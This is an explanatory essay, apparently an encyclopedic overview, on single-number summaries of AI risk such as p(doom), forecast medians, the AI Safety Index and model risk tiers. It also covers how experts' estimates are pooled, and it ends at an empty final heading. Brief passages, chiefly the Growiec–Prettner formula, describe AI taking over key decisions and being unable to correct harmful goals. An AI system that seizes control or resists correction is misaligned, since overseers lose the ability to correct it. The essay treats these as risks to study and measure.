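# Single-number summaries of AI risk: what they leave out, how they are made and how people respond

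## The four kinds of summary and the terms they use

A single-number summary of AI risk is one figure or label that stands in for a larger judgement about how much harm AI may do, how likely that harm is, or how soon it could come. A prominent example came on the evening of 8 September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned that day and warned on the social network X that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), replied that Coxon was right. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and gave his own estimate: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade."

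Hubinger's estimate is for the death of every human, which is narrower than the "catastrophe" to which many other people attach a number. It covers the next decade, so until about September 2036. The sign ">" gives a minimum but no maximum, so both 11% and 60% would fit. The word "personally" shows that this is Hubinger's own belief and not a company estimate. He attached no explicit condition, but the British radio station Gaydio reported his view that the risk from present models "is low". According to Gaydio, his concern was superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, arising once AI systems build smarter versions of themselves.

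Retellings lost some of this detail almost at once. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted the post correctly but a few lines later gave the deadline as 2030, which shortens the period from ten years to about four. Shendruk may have confused Hubinger's "next decade" with Coxon's "end of the decade". Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, kept the decade but replaced the figure with a "non-zero chance", which would also describe a chance of one in a billion.

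Hubinger's figure is a **p(doom)** ("probability of doom"), a person's stated probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. The event, deadline and conditions vary by speaker.

A **timeline median** is the date by which a forecaster thinks a stated AI milestone is as likely as not to have happened. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, roughly the stage at which a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, the co-author who expected it soonest, had previously given a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029, so his median was around the end of 2028. On 10 November 2026, Kokotajlo and all his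 co-authors said that it would likely arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown.

A **composite index** is one score computed from several indicators. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale technological risks, publishes one called the *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven reviewers graded nine AI companies on 37 indicators of responsible conduct. Anthropic came first in the July edition with a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

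A **risk tier** is one of a few ordered labels, such as "High" or "Critical", given to a model, a use or a company. OpenAI launched the models GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026. It rated both Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical capabilities, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Astra also reached High for the ability to improve AI itself, but Sol did not. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document released at launch, has separate sets of tests for High and Critical biological capabilities.

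No formula converts one of these summaries into another. A company's grade of C+ describes how the company behaves, and a model's rating of Critical describes what the model can do. Neither gives the probability that anyone will die. An early median forecast date for an AI milestone is alarming only to someone who thinks the milestone is dangerous.

### History of p(doom)

The earliest known use of the abbreviation "p(doom)" is by a sceptic, the programmer Tim Tyler, in a comment posted on 25 May 2009 on LessWrong, a discussion forum about rationality and AI. Tyler wondered why people had overestimated p(doom) so consistently. He suspected attention-seeking, and suggested that frightening people might be good marketing.

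For more than a decade the term was shorthand, and partly a joke, among the forum's regulars and some AI researchers. It spread in 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 that March, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind modern AI, began to warn the public about the technology. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, an essay against the figure, links the term's rise to an open letter that researchers signed the same year. It adds that some people quote a p(doom) mainly to show that they belong to the group that uses the term.

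General news coverage followed in September 2026. Coxon's resignation post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), and Hubinger's reply supplied the number used in the story. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, called the term "suddenly mainstream". Inside a lab, according to Axios, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, but new readers outside compare it with the risk they would accept from an aeroplane.

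### The range of personal figures

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists the p(doom) figures of twelve well-known people, from 0% for the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen to 99.9% for the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Scribner gives Yampolskiy's figure as 99.99%. Cosmos Institute compares this spread to cardiologists who study the same scans and put the chance of heart failure anywhere from 0.1% to 99%. The comparison is only partly fair, because people who state a p(doom) have often answered different questions, while the cardiologists are all estimating one event in one patient.

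| Person | Published figure | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, AI researcher | below 0.01% (2024) | AI wiping out humanity, which he called less likely than an asteroid doing so |
| Evan Hubinger | above 10% (2026) | the death of all humans within a decade |
| Yoshua Bengio | about 20% (2023) | AI turning out "catastrophic" |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% (2025) | things going "really, really badly" |
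| Paul Christiano, alignment researcher | 46% (2023) | humanity irreversibly spoiling its future within ten years of building powerful AI |
| Geoffrey Irving, AI safety researcher | 50% (2026) | the outcome if someone creates superintelligence |

One person can hold several of these numbers without contradiction. Christiano put the chance of a spoiled future at 46%, but the chance of an AI takeover at only about 20%. In 2024 Hinton said his own impression was above 50%, but he lowered it to 10–20% after allowing for the opinions of people who disagreed with him. Lists also simplify what people said. Grey and Segerie list Holden Karnofsky at 50%. In a 2022 essay, Karnofsky, who then ran the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, would give only a range. He had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of a takeover under 10% or over 90%, supposing that very powerful AI arrived soon.

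Grey and Segerie give three reasons why the figures are hard to compare: many people name no timeframe, they mean different things by "doom", and their estimates depend heavily on assumptions about how AI will develop and how institutions will respond. *Disambiguating Doom*, a LessWrong post, distinguishes the death of billions from the death of everyone, and both from the loss of most of the future's potential value, which could happen with people still alive. A commenter on another post, *Taboo P(doom)*, says that "the probability of doom" usually means the chance that a disaster will happen, but some may hear it as the chance that disaster is already unavoidable.

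Better definitions would therefore narrow the spread of estimates, but they could hardly eliminate it, because no choice of event or deadline plausibly reconciles LeCun's estimate with Yampolskiy's. Some people who give estimates also put little weight on them. Hinton told CNN in August 2026 that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", as Scribner reported.

### Statistical terms

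**Probability** commonly means either a frequency or a degree of belief. In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt worked out from parish death records that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. That is a frequency, and anyone with the same records could check it. A p(doom) is a degree of belief, meaning how confident one person is given what that person knows. Cosmos Institute, which uses Graunt to draw the contrast, notes that the theory requires only that such beliefs be consistent with each other. Someone who gives 10% to extinction by 2036 must give 90% to survival until then, and at least 10% to extinction by 2050. Someone who starts from 1% can be just as consistent, so meeting this requirement doesn't show which figure is right.

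**Odds** express the same belief as a ratio of the chance that something happens to the chance that it does not. A probability of 10% is odds of 1:9, 20% is 1:4, and 50% is 1:1. The difference between the two scales matters most near 0% and 100%. Going from 99% to 99.99% adds less than one percentage point but raises the odds about a hundredfold, from 99:1 to 9,999:1. New evidence multiplies the odds, and zero times anything is zero, so no evidence could change the mind of a person who truly held Andreessen's figure of 0%.

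Suppose five people state probabilities of 1%, 2%, 5%, 12% and 80%. The **mean** is their sum divided by five, which is 20%. The **median** is the middle value, 5%. If the highest answer drops from 80% to 30%, the mean halves to 10% and the median remains 5%. Surveys of AI researchers show the same kind of gap between mean and median, so a headline figure for "the average expert" depends on which one the writer used.

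A **distribution** is the full spread of someone's belief over the possible outcomes, and a **percentile** is a point along it. A commenter on the *Q1 2026 timelines update*, a post about forecasts of advanced AI, gave a 25th percentile of about mid-2028 for the full automation of AI research and a median (the 50th percentile) of about early 2031. This means a 25% chance that it happens before mid-2028, a 25% chance that it happens between then and early 2031, and a 50% chance that it happens later or never. Medians are useful here partly because a mean date does not exist if the event might never happen. The commenter admitted that these views were not very stable on reflection.

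A **conditional probability** is the probability of one event given that something else is true. Suppose a forecaster sees a 50% chance that someone builds superintelligence by 2040, a 20% chance of catastrophe by then if that happens, and no chance of catastrophe otherwise. The overall probability of catastrophe by 2040 is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%. The forecaster could honestly report either 20% or 10%, so two people with identical beliefs could appear to disagree by a factor of two. In 2023, Bengio cited a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level abilities within a decade, and a better than 50% chance that AI, or people using it, would then turn it against humanity on a large scale. Multiplying those gives more than 25%, but he said about 20%, so other considerations must have lowered his estimate.

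Risk tiers are **ordered categories**, which support less arithmetic than measured quantities do. A probability of 20% is twice a probability of 10%, but Critical ranks above High by no defined amount, and the two can't be averaged until somebody assigns numbers to them. Letter grades are also ordered categories. The Future of Life Institute gives them values on the American grade-point scale, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, to calculate scores such as Anthropic's 2.66. Converting scores back into letters loses detail. For example, OpenAI at 2.28 and Google DeepMind at 2.01 both received a C.

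### Why people summarise

The most obvious reason to summarize is speed. A legislator can take in "C+" or "above 10%" in a second, but few will read the evidence on 37 indicators for nine companies.

Numbers also let people compare causes that otherwise have little in common. The mathematician Timothy Gowers used one to explain why he had joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) wrote that if mathematicians can lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million, which is the world's population of more than eight billion multiplied by 0.001. This figure is right only if "0.1%" means a tenth of a percentage point. Cutting a 10% risk by one part in a thousand would save about 800,000 lives in expectation.

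Someone who gives a figure can also say what figure would change their decision, which shows critics what they would have to prove. A statement such as "the risk is serious" doesn't show them this. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and was among the first to work on AI risk, once argued online that the odds of badly made AI wiping out humanity were easily above 10%. He added that a convincing case for under 1% would be enough for him to set AI aside until people had dealt with likelier dangers.

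That is already a form of accountability. The Future of Life Institute seeks another by publishing its grades, which are meant to make companies' safety practices comparable and create "reputational pressure" on the laggards. The usual model for holding forecasters accountable is the work of the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that expert predictions were often too vague to hold anyone to. His remedy, as Harford describes it, was to tie each forecast to an objective measure, set a deadline and wait. Waiting is little use for forecasts of human extinction. Tetlock is now involved in a project in which AI forecasters estimate the chance of AI disasters of many sizes, starting from the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds. They put the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. It isn't safe to wait and check those two figures, but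 people will be able to score the same forecasters on their estimates for smaller disasters.

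## What a single figure leaves out

Tetlock's forecasts specify a death toll and a date. Many people who quote a p(doom) give neither, and they also tend to leave out their assumptions, how the catastrophe would happen and how readily they would change their minds.

### The event and the deadline

A single p(doom) figure doesn't show which outcomes the person giving it counts as doom. According to one critic of the term on LessWrong, some people think AI could well kill 99.999% of humanity but still put their p(doom) near 0%, because they expect AI to keep thousands of people alive for science. Another forum user imagines a conversation in which Alice gives a p(doom) of 90% and Bob gives 5%, although both think AI will very probably take over humanity's future and neither is much worried that it will kill everyone. Their figures differ because Alice counts a takeover as doom and Bob counts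 only extinction. Alice wrongly concludes that Bob puts the chance of a takeover at 5%, when he puts it at 95%.

People who give a risk figure without a date may mean the next five or ten years, the rest of the century, or all of future time. The choice of period makes a large difference. If the risk is the same every year, h, then the chance of getting through n years is (1 − h)ⁿ. A 10% risk over ten years means that (1 − h)¹⁰ = 0.9, so h is about 1.05%. A 10% risk by 2100, which is 74 years away, means that (1 − h)⁷⁴ = 0.9, so h is about 0.14%. The ten-year estimate therefore implies more than seven times as much risk in any given year. If that yearly risk continued until 2100, the total risk would be 54%. The estimate for 2100 implies a risk of only 1.4% over the next decade.

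The convenient assumption of a constant risk doesn't fit the fears that many people describe. Hubinger's concern starts when AI systems build smarter versions of themselves, which would concentrate most of the danger in the years around that point. Two people might both think superintelligence has a 10% chance of proving fatal soon after it arrives, but one expects it in 2032 and the other in 2045. Both would give 10% for the century, but for the next decade the first would give 10% and the second about 0%. With a ten-year deadline, one sounds alarmed and the other complacent, even though they disagree only about when the technology will come.

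### The conditions

Suppose Ana thinks there is a 20% chance that anyone builds advanced AI this century, and a 90% chance that it kills everyone if they do. Ben thinks there is a 90% chance that someone builds it, and a 20% chance that it kills everyone if they do. Both multiply their two numbers and say 18%.

Then a company announces that it has built advanced AI. Ana's p(doom) jumps to 90%, and Ben's edges up to 20%. They had disagreed all along about something that matters for policy. Ana has good reason to want the technology never built, while Ben expects it to arrive whatever happens and would rather work on making it go well. One participant in a forecasting tournament on existential risk had a similar experience, writing on LessWrong that arguing over a carefully defined p(doom) was frustrating but did reveal that the main disagreement was over whether AI would transform the world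 this century at all.

An estimate can also be conditional on what people decide to do. A forum commenter put the chance that any human will be alive in a hundred years at 7%, but at 98% if all AI research somehow stopped or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute somehow gained control of it. The chance that everyone dies is therefore 93% on the present course and 2% on the other, and the difference of 91 percentage points is the commenter's estimate of how much the choice matters. Someone who heard only "93%" could easily think the commenter had given up.

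Survey questions can carry conditions too. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard event. The organisers adapted a question from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, about the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, and added a parenthesis containing the word "unimpeded". The median answer before the event fell in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% among the researchers. The extra word can't explain the whole gap, because the audience had chosen to attend, picked from bands instead of writing a number, and answered more than two years later. But nobody can say how much of the gap it explains, which is a good reason to print the full question beside the result.

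### The causal route

In *ASI existential risk*, Michael Nielsen (2025) argues that the fundamental danger is the raw power superintelligence would give to whoever uses it, along with lower barriers to making dangerous technologies. Many people instead picture AI catastrophe as a machine escaping human control. Nielsen thinks many find that scenario implausible and mistakenly dismiss the whole risk for that reason.

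The remedy a person favours depends on how they expect a catastrophe to happen. Someone who gives 20% because of rogue AI should be keen on alignment research, but someone who gives the same figure for Nielsen's reasons may see little use in it, or even some harm. In his earlier *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), Nielsen argued that alignment work speeds up the development of AI systems by making them more attractive to customers and investors. He also thought that other people would easily remove the safeguards, as users of the image generator Stable Diffusion soon did.

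The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, make part of the route explicit by splitting the figure into four probabilities:

- p₁: someone builds transformative AI, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than people, within the chosen period;
- p₂: if so, AI takes over the most important decisions and humans can no longer interfere;
- p₃: if so, its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start (misalignment);
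- p₄: if its goals are good at first, it can't correct them when they later turn out to be harmful (non-corrigibility).

There are two ways to reach catastrophe, one through bad goals at the outset and one through goals that go wrong later, so

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

As far as Growiec and Prettner know, nobody has asked experts for the four components, so they made up values that roughly reproduce the totals of well-known people. They warn readers not to attribute the components to those people. Three of their scenarios are below. The last column gives the recalculated total if alignment at the moment of takeover is guaranteed (p₃ = 0).

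| Scenario | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | p(doom) | p(doom) if p₃ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Radically Agnostic" | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 18.8% | 12.5% |
| "Machines of Loving Grace" | 100% | 30% | 30% | 50% | 19.5% | 15% |
| "Grok Will Know Better" | 100% | 80% | 10% | 10% | 15.2% | 8% |

The first two totals are nearly equal, although the first person is completely uncertain and the second is certain that the technology is coming and fairly hopeful that humans will stay in charge. The third scenario has the lowest p(doom), but guaranteed alignment would reduce risk the most there, by 7.2 percentage points, compared with 6.3 in the first scenario and 4.5 in the second. Ranking these three people by p(doom) would therefore misidentify the most likely supporter of alignment research.

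Even this formula covers only takeover by AI. Growiec and Prettner say they leave out accidents and deliberate misuse. Much of what worries Nielsen would therefore have to be added separately.

### How firmly people hold a figure

Two people can give the same estimate but differ in how much new evidence would change it. Suppose Carla has studied the question for years and thinks the risk is 10%. Dev thinks the risk is 20% if one disputed theory about AI is right and zero if it is wrong. He considers the two equally likely, so his estimate is also 10%. If they had to bet today, they should accept the same odds. But an experiment that settled the theory would change Dev's estimate to 0% or 20%, and it might not change Carla's at all. Dev should therefore be willing to pay for the experiment before he decides anything, while Carla has much less reason to.

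A single figure also doesn't show which way someone's estimate has been moving. One critic on LessWrong imagines a gloomy man who starts with odds of 99:1 that humanity will die out in his lifetime, based only on his temperament. He then learns of a promising alignment technique, evidence that favours survival by 11 to 1. His odds fall to 9:1, so he reports a p(doom) of 90%. People who hear that figure will treat it as evidence for doom, even though the only evidence he has seen favours survival.

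The same critic distinguishes what a person concludes from their own reasoning from what they believe after taking everyone else's opinions into account. The critic can't tell a concrete story in which superintelligence goes well, and in that sense would answer 100%, but gives a much lower figure after allowing for ignorance. Hinton made the same kind of adjustment when he lowered his figure from above 50% to 10–20%. Which of the two numbers people report matters a great deal to anyone pooling the answers.

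### When a level of risk is enough for a decision

Suppose a catastrophe has probability p and would cost L, and some action would lower its probability by Δp at a cost of C. The expected loss is p × L without the action and (p − Δp) × L with it. Subtract one from the other and p disappears. What remains is a gain of Δp × L, so the action is worth taking when

Δp × L > C.

Someone can therefore think the risk is very high and rightly refuse to pay for something that wouldn't reduce it. People can also support an action without deciding how high the risk is. Gowers wrote that he didn't really know how worried he ought to be, and his argument about eight million expected lives depends only on the size of the reduction in risk.

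The level does matter at the bottom of the scale, because an action can't remove more risk than exists. If p is below C/L, the action can't be worth its cost however well it works. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses a value of $10 million per life, which is standard for United States government agencies. At that value, a safety programme that costs $1,000 per person has to cut each person's risk of death by at least 0.01 percentage points to be worth its cost. Someone who puts the whole risk at 0.005% can therefore reject the programme without knowing how well it works.

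Above that floor, a level is enough to decide on an action only if you can also estimate how well the action works. If it removes a fraction f of the risk, then Δp = f × p, and the action is worth taking when p > C/(f × L). If the $1,000 programme removes a hundredth of the risk, it is worth buying for anyone whose p(doom) is above 1%. If it removes a thousandth, the threshold rises to 10%, so someone at 5% should buy the programme in the first case but not in the second.

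Jones builds this into a model of how much a country should spend. The ratio of safety spending to consumption should equal the effectiveness of the spending times the risk times the value of life. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones starts with cautious numbers: effectiveness of 0.01, a risk of 1%, and a life worth 180 years of average consumption. Their product is 1.8%, which could justify spending a little under 2% of GDP. The full model accounts for how these quantities change as spending rises. Its main case also assumes a 1% risk, at most half of which spending can remove, and gives a much larger answer of 15.8% of GDP a year for a decade.

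With p(doom) still at 1%, the best amount to spend drops to 5.9% of GDP if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, and to nothing if it can remove only a tenth. Jones also ran ten million simulations with different assumptions, including risks anywhere from 0% to 2%. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, typically because the risk was tiny or too hard to reduce. None of these results depends on concern for future generations, whose welfare the main case leaves out.

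Growiec and Prettner use a different method and reach even larger sums. They imagine a benevolent planner choosing for all of humanity. In their scenario, the economy grows by 30% a year after AI takes over, and welfare counts for 3% less with each year of delay. To remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction, the planner would give up 87.5% of all consumption, every year, forever. The growth rate makes this less absurd than it sounds, because the remaining eighth would match the original total after about eight years.

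Growiec and Prettner also ask how large a one-off risk of extinction the planner would accept in exchange for all that growth. The answer is 0.28% with the degree of risk aversion they consider realistic, and about 45% with a somewhat lower degree. The answers differ so much because, in the first case, the benefits of extra wealth approach a ceiling as people get richer, so no amount of growth can make up for much danger. In the second case, the benefits keep rising without limit. A 10% risk is therefore about 35 times too high under the first assumption but well within the limit under the second. Growiec and Prettner prefer the first because it fits most studies of how individuals behave, though they admit that people's attitudes to personal risk may be a poor guide to how humanity should treat the risk of extinction.

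They conclude that the world's underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal". Their figures for willingness to pay don't quite establish this, because they are prices for removing the risk with certainty, which nobody can offer. The value of an actual research programme depends on how much risk it removes, and this factor brings Jones's answer to zero in a third of the simulations. Still, present spending is so far below either model's typical answer that safety research would have to be remarkably ineffective to justify spending so little.

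### The argument over the term

Some of the strongest objections to p(doom) come from people who think the danger is real. Critics on LessWrong accept vague statements but object to ones that sound exact, because two people can then misunderstand each other without noticing. A defender replied that "my p(doom) is 50%" is no vaguer than "I'm worried about AI risk" and is alarming on any reading. This is right about 50%, but it works less well for a figure such as 5%, which could come from someone like Bob who expects AI to take over. One of the critics also answered that people who hear "I'm worried" don't imagine that they now know the speaker's position.

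Nielsen believes the risk is serious, but he objects that a probability of doom leaves out human choice. When an imaginary interviewer in his 2023 notes asks for his own probability, he calls the concept "badly misleading" because humanity can make decisions that render catastrophe almost inevitable or extremely unlikely. He grew frustrated with the term after repeatedly hearing people at AI companies use it fatalistically, as though their own decisions did not affect the outcome. He thinks it is good for marketing but bad for understanding, and calls it a "conceptual hazard", an idea that can lead people into mistakes merely because they use it.

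Stating a forecast can also change how likely the predicted event is. One of the forum critics compares it to telling your wife that there is an 8% chance of divorce within five years. She may take this as a sign of weak commitment and answer with 14%, which leaves the marriage in more trouble than before. Similarly, when the leader of a company or country predicts that rivals will never slow down, those rivals may become less likely to do so. Some optimists give a low p(doom) because they trust humanity to see the danger and slow down, which can mislead listeners into thinking there is no need to slow down.

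The usual reply is that hardly anyone has enough influence for this to matter. One commenter guessed that the difference between their own best and worst future choices would change the probability by less than 0.01 percentage points. For such a person, forecasting AI catastrophe is much like forecasting the weather. The reply is far weaker for the people Nielsen was complaining about, who work at the companies that build the systems. The commenter who gave the 7% and 98% figures also showed that a probability doesn't have to be fatalistic if it comes with the alternatives, so Nielsen's argument is much stronger against a bare number than against probabilities in general.

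Yudkowsky, who some forum readers had assumed originated p(doom), wishes people would stop using it. In 2008 he had warned against turning hunches into numerical probabilities because "numbers should come from numbers". He would rather ask people for the minimum policy they think is both necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction, which at least forces them to explain how they think the world works. But other users objected that the question doesn't specify whose policy it means, and a United Nations treaty is very different from a rule inside one company. They said it suits a single dramatic measure better than several modest ones that would work together, and that it treats prevention as all or nothing, when any real policy would leave some risk. One commenter asked whether "prevent" meant getting the risk down to 50%, 10%, 1% or 0%, which people could answer only by giving probabilities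 again.

The most practical defence comes from the host of *Doom Debates*, an online show that asks every guest for a p(doom). He concedes most of the criticism, and says that if everybody's figure lay between 10% and 90%, arguing over whether 30% or 70% was the better answer would be a waste of time. But more than a third of his guests either dispute the idea of such a probability or give a figure outside that range, such as 0.1%. He says the answer may therefore carry only about one bit of information, as much as an evenly balanced yes-or-no question, but he considers it a "high-order bit" that shows roughly where a guest stands before the details come up. His estimate is about right, since learning which group a guest belongs to gives 0.92 bits if exactly a third of guests fall outside the range.

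### Whether the figure predicts policy

The host also makes the testable claim that his guests' views on policy often follow from whether their p(doom) is in a range he considers sane. His best example is a debate between Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, and Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst. Tegmark gave a figure above 90% and Ball one below 0.1%, and the host thought this gap explained their disagreement over policy well.

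A proper test would ask many people for both a numerical p(doom) and their views on particular policies. The closest is Field's (2025) survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, which asked 111 AI experts to respond to a series of statements and to say when humanity should build AI that outdoes the best human scientists. One of the strongest correlations Field found was between the date people preferred and how seriously they took the risk. Those who wanted such AI soon tended to agree that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", averaging 3.4 on a five-point scale, while those who wanted it never built averaged 1.8.

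This partly supports the host. Field asked people whether they agreed with statements, not for probabilities. Only about a tenth of those invited took part, and people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply. The cause could also run the other way, if people who want the technology soon persuade themselves that it is safe. And some people who played down the danger still wanted researchers to take it seriously. 43% of respondents agreed that people generally overstate the catastrophic risks and 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. Only 17% thought that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time.

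The prediction fails among people who give similar figures. Growiec and Prettner point out that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have mentioned probabilities of roughly 10–25%, yet all three keep building. In their preferred case, the planner would refuse to go ahead at anything above 0.28%. The executives may value the benefits of AI more highly than the planner does, or care less about the danger. They may also believe that a rival would build the same systems if they stopped. Stopping would then barely change the risk, and under the decision rule they should carry on whether their p(doom) was 10% or 25%.

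## Combining many estimates into one

Statisticians and philosophers have proposed several rules for combining many estimates into one. Applied to the same answers, the common rules can give results that differ by a factor of almost three.

### The rules and a worked example

Suppose three forecasters put the probability of the same catastrophe, by the same date, at 1%, 10% and 60%. In the formulas below, x₁ to xₙ are the estimates of n people.

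| Rule | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (x₁ + … + xₙ) / n | 23.7% |
| Median | the middle value | 10% |
| Trimmed mean | the mean after dropping the highest and lowest | 10% |
| Geometric mean of probabilities | (x₁ × … × xₙ)^(1/n) | 8.4% |
| Geometric mean of odds ("pooled odds") | o = (o₁ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), where oᵢ = xᵢ / (1 − xᵢ); then o / (1 + o) | 10.6% |

The last rule converts the three probabilities to odds of 0.0101, 0.1111 and 1.5. Their product is 0.00168, and its cube root is 0.119, which converts back to a probability of 0.119 / 1.119, or 10.6%. This is close to the median only by coincidence. If the third forecaster says 95% instead of 60%, the median is still 10%, but the pooled-odds estimate rises to 21.7% and the mean to 35.3%.

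The geometric mean of probabilities can produce chances of a catastrophe and of avoiding it that don't add up to 100%. Estimates of 1%, 10% and 60% give an 8.4% chance of catastrophe, while the corresponding chances of avoiding it (99%, 90% and 40%) give 70.9%, for a total of only 79.3%. Rescaling the two results to total 100% raises the chance of catastrophe to 10.6%. This corrected method is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the odds.

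Trimming is useful only with more than three answers. For the five estimates used earlier (1%, 2%, 5%, 12% and 80%), the trimmed mean is 6.3%, the median is 5% and the mean is 20%.

An analyst can also give more weight to people with better forecasting records. Suppose the best of the three forecasters gets half the weight and the others a quarter each. If the best forecaster said 1%, the weighted mean is 18%, and pooling the odds with the same weights gives 6.0%. If the best forecaster said 60%, the figures are about 33% and 18.3%.

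A single answer of 0% makes the result of both geometric rules zero, because they multiply the answers together. Pooling the twelve public figures' estimates this way would give 0% because of Marc Andreessen's answer alone. Dietrich and List's *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (2014) avoids the problem by applying geometric rules only to people who give every possibility some chance. An analyst might instead replace the zero with a small number, but the result then depends heavily on the number chosen. If the first of the three forecasters says 0%, treating that as one in a thousand gives pooled odds of 5.2%, and treating it as one in a million gives 0.5%.

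### Arguments for the mean, pooled odds and the median

The mean has the advantage of being simple. Clemen's *Combining forecasts* (1989) reviewed over 200 works and found that simple combinations often did about as well as complicated ones.

Whatever the true value is, the mean of several estimates has a smaller squared error than the estimates have on average, unless they are all the same. No other rule for combining estimates guarantees this. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2025) gives the example of three people guessing the weight of a marrow at a county fair. They guess 100, 94 and 93 kilograms, and it weighs 91. Their squared errors average about 31, but the squared error of their mean guess is about 22. Someone who knows nothing about a subject therefore has a good reason to trust the mean of the experts' estimates over any one expert's estimate.

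The guarantee depends on squaring the errors. For probabilities, the squared error is called the Brier score. It is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The main alternative is the log score, a penalty of −ln(x), where x is the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened. Pooled odds have the matching guarantee under the log score. If a catastrophe happens, forecasters who said 1% and 0.01% have almost the same Brier score (0.98 and 1.00), but their log penalties are 4.6 and 9.2. The choice between the mean and pooled odds therefore depends partly on how much the difference between 1% and 0.01% matters.

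A much-discussed post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site about how to do the most good, argues that the method used to combine estimates matters a lot. Suppose an outsider gives an event a 10% chance and a well-informed insider gives it 0.1%. The mean is 5.05%. If the insider says 0.01% instead, the mean hardly moves, to 5.005%, but the geometric mean of the odds, converted back to a probability, falls from 1.04% to 0.33%. According to the post, the insider's stronger evidence should make a difference to the combined estimate.

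He also cites a test by Ville Satopää and colleagues, who combined forecasts from 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions and found that pooled odds beat both the mean and the median. A reader of the post then tried the three methods on about 850 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. With extra weight on recent forecasts, the average log penalty was 0.370 for pooled odds, 0.380 for the median and 0.392 for the mean. Without that weighting, the penalty for pooled odds was 0.409, so the weighting mattered more than the choice of formula.

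*Average probabilities, not log odds*, a forum essay, defends the opposite view. In a reply to the post, the essay's author said that forecasters in such tests had been too cautious, so a rule that gave more extreme answers was bound to do well. To check, the post's author adjusted how extreme each rule's answers were so that each rule performed at its best. Pooled odds still did slightly better on the log score, but the two rules tied on the Brier score.

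Some forecasters make this adjustment on purpose and call it extremising. They raise the pooled odds to a power greater than 1, on the theory that each person has only part of the evidence and so stays too close to 50%. A power of 1.5 turns the 10.6% in the example into 3.9%, and a power of 2.5 turns it into 0.5%. On Metaculus, a power of 1.5 improved the forecasts, but 2.5 worsened the log score. The site's users were much less underconfident after 2020, so the best power had changed. Forecasts of existential catastrophe have no track record from which to choose a power.

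Another objection to pooled odds is that they can lead to bad decisions. Suppose you can take 10 for certain or gamble on a prize of 500, and two experts put your chance of winning at 10% and 0.1%. The gamble is worth about 25 if you use the mean of the two probabilities, and about 5 if you pool the odds. Now suppose the second expert says one in a billion, and the prize is 500,000. The gamble is worth about 25,000 using the mean, but still only about 5 using pooled odds, which is less than the certain 10. The critic who posed this case thinks it would be crazy to turn down the gamble when one of two experts gives you a 10% chance of winning that much. Similarly, nobody should sleep in a house that one of two surveyors gives a 50% chance of collapsing that night, however confident the other surveyor is that it won't.

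Both sides agree that the mean is correct if exactly one estimate is right and you have no idea which. For estimates of 10% and 0.1%, the mean is about 5%. A commenter on *Dissolving AI Risk*, an essay about uncertainty in AI forecasts, gives the extreme case of a 1% chance that we live in a world with no risk and a 99% chance that we live in a doomed one. The geometric mean of the risks is zero, but the right answer is 99%. The defender of pooled odds recommends the mean for models with mutually exclusive assumptions, and pooled odds for estimates from people who have each weighed all the considerations. Estimates of AI risk include both kinds. To the extent that people disagree because they hold rival theories of how AI will behave, the case for the mean is stronger than the Metaculus results suggest.

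One careless or attention-seeking answer can hardly change the median, but using the median can also hide real disagreement. Suppose three experts estimate the probabilities of extinction, a permanent loss of control, and neither. Each gives 80% to a different outcome and 10% to each of the other two. The median for every outcome is 10%, so the three medians add up to 30% rather than 100%.

### What no rule can do

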